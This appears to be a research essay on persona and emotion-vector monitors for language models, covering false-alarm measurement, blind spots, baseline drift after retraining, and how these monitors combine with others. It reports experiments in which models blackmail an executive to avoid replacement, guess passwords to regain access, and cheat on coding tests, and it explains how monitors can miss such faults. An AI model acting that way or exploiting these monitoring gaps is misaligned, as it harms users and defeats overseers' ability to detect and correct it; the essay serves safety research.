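An operator could measure precision by running a persona monitor in the background of a live service for a month, without blocking anything. The operator would have to fix the threshold, the list of traits and the definition of harm beforehand, and users would need to have agreed to having their conversations reviewed. The false-alarm rate would be easy to estimate, because harmful conversations are so rare that the rate almost equals the share of traffic that triggers an alert. The operator should report this rate separately for each language, task and group of customers, and again after a model update.

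To measure precision, people would have to read a random sample of the alerts. If the true precision were 0.9%, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 18 harmful conversations, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.4%. That range is narrow enough to decide whether reading the alerts is worth the reviewers' time.

The study would also need a comparison that separates the effect of persona from that of topic. For each sampled alert, the operator would pick an unflagged conversation with the same task and language and similar user messages. Reviewers would read all 4,000 conversations without knowing which ones the monitor had flagged. If they found 18 harmful conversations among the alerts and almost none in the matched group, the persona readings would add information beyond the topic. If they found about 18 in each group, the monitor would only be detecting risky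 topics, which the operator could do more easily from the users' text. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take eight people about a week.

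## What the monitor would miss

Reviewing alerts would show an operator how many involved real harm, but not how much harm the monitor missed. A persona monitor can miss a problem because its developer left out the relevant feature, or because the model does harm while in its usual character. It can also miss a brief state that averaging hides, or a change in the model that has shifted the monitor's baseline for normal behavior.

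### Traits and characters nobody listed

The persona space that Lu and colleagues mapped accounts for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats. That might look like an estimate of coverage, but it measures something else. The share of variation explained is

Σ ‖P(xᵢ − x̄)‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where xᵢ is the activation for one response, x̄ is the average over all responses, and P keeps only the part of a difference that lies within persona space. A fault that moved activations entirely within that space could be fully visible even if the share were 20%. A fault that moved them at right angles to it would be invisible even if the share were 90%.

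The figure shows how much a persona monitor ignores. Suppose a model gives two parents equally calm, kind answers about a child's medicine, but one answer has the dose wrong by a factor of ten. A monitor that measures only character traits would probably score the two answers alike.

The list of roles also limits what the map contains. The 275 roles could have produced 550 vectors, one each for full and partial role-play, but every model lacked at least 87 of them because it gave too few suitable responses. Some gaps are harmless. A model that always played a pirate fully, for example, would have no partial role-play responses to average for that role. Other gaps may come from roles the model refused to play, which could include the characters a safety team would most like to recognise.

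When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the leading dimension again resembled closeness to the assistant, running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. The main dimension therefore probably doesn't depend much on which list they used. Whether the analysis finds a rarer trait depends more on the list, because a list without swindlers is unlikely to produce a separate direction for swindling.

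Whether the model plays a character or narrates one may also matter. *Many Are My Names* reports a core set of autoencoder features that are shared when a model answers as the assistant and when it plays an assigned role, but absent when it narrates a character in a story. A direction found by telling a model to be a swindler might therefore give a different reading when the model narrates a swindler. That could mean fewer false alarms for novelists, but it also means developers can't assume a feature works in settings where they haven't tested it.

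Changing a single neuron can make a language model drop its assistant identity. Researchers took each of the 442,368 neurons (the individual units in a model's layers) in one language model, pushed it up and then down on its own, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

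The 34,220 figure counts replies rather than distinct personas, and many neurons may lead to the same character. A persona also has consistent traits, which one answer can't establish. And an artificial push may put a model in a state that ordinary conversation never reaches.

Results from a smaller model add to these doubts. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make Qwen3.5-4B play a guarded but sometimes warm texting partner by changing one neuron's activation. They first tried four published recipes, but none produced the intended manner. The "Partner" neuron made the model insert words such as "partner", and the "Secret obsession" neuron made it repetitive and incoherent.

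The researchers then found a better candidate neuron by comparing activations on eight pairs of guarded and eager replies. On a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), one of their three AI raters gave the model an average of 1.17 without steering and 2.92 when it was steered with this neuron. But steering with each of three randomly selected neurons also raised the average, to between 1.50 and 1.83. Some of the strange identities in the larger search could likewise be a general effect of disturbing the model.

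The chosen neuron's effect also depended on the prompt. On ordinary assistant tasks, it barely changed the model's performance. When the model was in character and had to multiply 9 by 6, it gave the right answer in only one of three trials at the lower strength, and sometimes replied, "Who cares about math". A label based on one prompt may therefore be a poor description of what the neuron does under another.

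The search supports the narrower conclusion that a model can depart from its assistant identity in a great many ways, and that a short list of roles is unlikely to cover them all.

### Harm in the usual character

A longer list of characters wouldn't help if the model misbehaved while staying in its usual character. Lu and colleagues found that models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely answered harmful questions, which is reassuring about harm that users request. Their results don't cover a model that cheats on a task or conceals a mistake while sounding like its usual self. The early version of Claude Opus 5 that guessed passwords, for example, was trying to get back into a service, which doesn't require a new character.

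Cheating does sometimes affect persona features. Latent #10, for example, was more active in the reward-hacking version of GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that the effect can depend on how a model learned the bad behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using either full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves those weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

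After training with low-rank LoRA, which adds very few weights, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. The cosine between the shift in each model's average activations and a direction for the misaligned persona was +0.17 for the smallest LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model had moved slightly away from that persona, even though its training data taught it to put security holes in users' code.

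A monitor set to detect a rise along that direction would have measured a small fall. A code scanner would be a better safeguard here, just as Goodfire's probes are a more direct check for reward hacking. But both cosines are small, and the results come from one model family, some of them from a single training run.

Even when training produces broad misalignment, a persona direction may capture only part of it. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half of the misalignment remained.

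Drake and Eberstadt also distinguish two changes that can look the same in a model's answers. Fine-tuning can strengthen a bad persona, or it can weaken earlier safety training and move the model back towards its base version. The two changes are nearly at right angles in activation space, so a persona reading could miss the second almost entirely. Adding a reading for the second change would not fully solve the problem, because that change is large but not specific to emergent misalignment.

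Anthropic wants to study how far its persona selection model holds for models of different sizes and with different training. If the character a model plays explains less of its behaviour in larger or more heavily trained models, a persona monitor would cover less of that behaviour with each generation.

### States that pass

A model's behavior can also come from something more like a mood than a trait. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for internal signals of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion about a character who experiences it. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated features of the text, they removed the directions along which activations varied most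 in emotionally neutral transcripts.

The resulting emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. The researchers say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

Emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a lasting mood. This makes them different from a trait that a monitor could average over a whole conversation. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes two experiments in which a passing signal influenced serious misbehaviour.

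In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

In Anthropic's example, the "desperate" vector first became active as the model read other people's desperate emails. It rose again as the model considered how little time was left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails. Steering with this vector made blackmail more common, and steering with the "calm" vector made it less common, so both vectors influence whether the model chooses blackmail.

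A moderate push towards anger increased blackmail, but a strong push led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A monitor that gave anger a fixed weight could therefore predict blackmail badly. Reducing "nervous" activation also increased blackmail, which suggests testing the combination of high desperation and low nervousness.

In the second experiment, the model faced programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than any correct solution could. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and used a shortcut that worked only for such lists. Once the tests passed, the vector's activity fell. Across a set of similar tasks, steering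 with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

Scores on a panel of traits such as warmth, candour and malice might look normal throughout both episodes. Averaging the scores over a whole reply would also dilute a spike that lasted only a few words.

Developers could add emotion vectors to the profile and read them over short stretches of text. They might be able to take the readings before the reply begins. In a test with eight prompts, emotion readings taken just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings over its first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message.

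But the added readings would also raise false alerts. The "desperate" vector responded to other people's emails before it had anything to do with the model's decision, and it also activated when a long coding session was using up its token allowance. A thriller about a hostage would presumably have a similar effect. To judge whether such a reading is useful, an operator would need to know how often it rises in conversations where nothing goes wrong.

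### When the standard of normal moves

A monitor with the right features may still miss a problem, because it compares each reply with a reference set. If the operator collects that set again after bad training, the new behaviour can count as normal.

The effect is easiest to see when training adds the same vector to every activation, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can in effect do. Every persona profile x then becomes x + s, where s is a fixed list of changes in the readings. With the old average μ, the monitor's score is

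(x + s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x + s − μ)

which tends to be higher than before. If the operator collects a new reference set, the average becomes μ + s. The covariance matrix Σ stays the same, because all the profiles moved together. The new score is

(x + s − μ − s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x + s − μ − s) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

so the shift cancels completely. Every reply gets the score it would have had if the bad training had never happened.

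Suppose a monitor reads 12 unrelated traits and flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, and bad training then raises the malice reading by two standard deviations in every conversation. If the readings follow a bell curve, a monitor still using the old reference set would flag about 1.4% of conversations. At a service with 10 million conversations a day, alerts would rise from 10,000 to about 140,000, and staff would notice. A new reference set drawn from the retrained model would bring alerts back to 10,000, because the monitor would treat the higher level of malice as average.

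This puts coverage in conflict with controlling false alarms. An operator has good reason to recalibrate after a harmless update, and Shire and Kim found that new thresholds restored their probes' false-alarm rate. Vetter and colleagues show why even harmless updates disturb readings. In their models, 7% to 27% of autoencoder features shifted after fine-tuning on good or bad advice, and most had no apparent connection to alignment. An operator can't tell from a jump in alerts alone whether a harmless or harmful update caused it.

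The monitor can miss a large change that builds up over many small updates. If each of 12 monthly updates raises the malice reading by 0.2 standard deviations, and the operator collects a new reference set every time, no month will look unusual, but the reading will rise by 2.4 standard deviations over the year.

Real shifts are not exactly constant, but persona geometry in emergently misaligned models suggests that treating them as constant is a fair approximation. Across several model families, a single shared shift accounted for most of the movement of 48 to 200 roles after narrow fine-tuning, and no role moved in the opposite direction. A control model that stayed aligned also shifted, so a shift alone does not indicate misalignment.

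A new average would not cancel a change in the assistant's position relative to the other roles. The assistant often moved further than they did, and the gap grew with the share of misaligned answers. But only the Qwen family had enough fine-tuned models for a meaningful statistical test. An operator also couldn't measure the gap from ordinary traffic, where the model mostly answers as the assistant. They would have to make each new version play the other roles and compare the results with the previous version's.

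Even that comparison could give a false alarm or miss a fault. The assistant axis rotated as much in a model that had become incoherent but not misaligned as in the misaligned models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking both a model's persona geometry and its answers throughout harmful fine-tuning, and comparing them with matched harmless runs. It also suggests training a model on harmful data while preserving how its other personas answer questionnaires. If the assistant still became more like a villain while the other personas stayed in place, a monitor that checked only the overall arrangement of personas could miss the change.

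One remedy is to keep the original reference set permanently. The operator could use a new set to control the number of alerts, but only after comparing the old and new models on identical prompts and testing the new model's behaviour. Training a model until the reading looks normal again would be riskier. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while it learned from bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Matched random steering did not raise it. Nadaf points out that the model had 7 billion parameters and that other ways of removing the direction reduced misalignment, so the result is a warning about one method.

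Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because a developer trains them on the activations of one version of the model. For example, a toy autoencoder with two latents, whose directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), rebuilds the activation (2, 1, 0) perfectly, with readings of 2 and 1. If later training changes the activation to (2, 1, 3), the readings and the rebuilt copy stay the same, and the whole change ends up in the reconstruction error.

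A real dictionary has far more latents than the activation has numbers, so some mixture of them could usually represent the change. But an autoencoder may use only a few dozen latents per token, and it learned which ones to use from the earlier version of the model. It might leave the change in its reconstruction error or assign it to latents with unrelated labels. The more a model changes between its base version and its final one, the greater this risk.

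The developer can check for a poor fit by comparing the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the same text before and after training the language model. Retraining the autoencoder would reduce the error, but somebody would then have to interpret the new latents, and there would be no earlier readings to compare them with.

### Whether other monitors miss the same things

A determined adversary can also evade activation monitors, so an operator should not treat the absence of alerts as proof of safety. Supporters of persona monitoring can accept all these gaps and still argue for it, because every monitor misses something and the misses may differ. The share of problems that get past both the persona monitor and the others is

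share missed by the others × share of those misses that the persona monitor also misses

Suppose a service's existing monitors catch 80% of problems and a persona monitor catches only 20%. If the persona monitor is equally likely to catch any problem, adding it cuts the share of undetected problems from 20% to 16%. If it catches only problems the others already catch, the share stays at 20%. If it catches exactly the ones they miss, the share falls to zero. The persona monitor's 20% catch rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it is worth running.

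Anthropic's emotion research comes closest to showing that monitors that read text and monitors that read activations miss different cases. When the researchers reduced "calm" activation, the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters, which a text monitor could easily notice. When they increased "desperate" activation, it cheated just as much, but in some cases its reasoning was composed and methodical. A monitor that looked for distress in the text would have missed those cases, while one that read the "desperate" vector would have flagged them.

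The researchers induced the desperation by steering the model, so a high reading was guaranteed. The experiment doesn't show how often the reading is high when an unsteered model cheats in a calm tone. A text monitor could also ignore the tone and find the shortcut in the code. Anthropic suggests that emotion vectors might make better monitors than a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations. That is plausible, but for the same reason the monitor would also flag harmless conversations.

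Researchers could test the argument directly by collecting 1,000 failures that occurred without steering and played no part in choosing the persona features. In some, the model would change character, and in others it would cheat while keeping its usual character. Some would come from pressure on impossible tasks, and the rest from models with bad training, with a newly collected reference set for those models.

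The researchers would first run a linear probe and a text monitor at their normal thresholds and collect the failures that both missed. They would then add the persona monitor, allowing it to flag another 0.1% of harmless conversations, and count how many of the missed failures it caught. If the first two monitors had missed 200 failures and the persona monitor caught 20 of them, it would have found 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Random alerts at the same rate would catch 0.2 on average.

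Random alerts are easy to beat, so the researchers should also lower the thresholds of the probe and the text monitor until they produce the same number of additional alerts. If those alerts caught 30 of the 200 failures, an operator would do better without the persona monitor, but if they caught only five, it would be worth using, at least for the causes behind the 20 failures it found.
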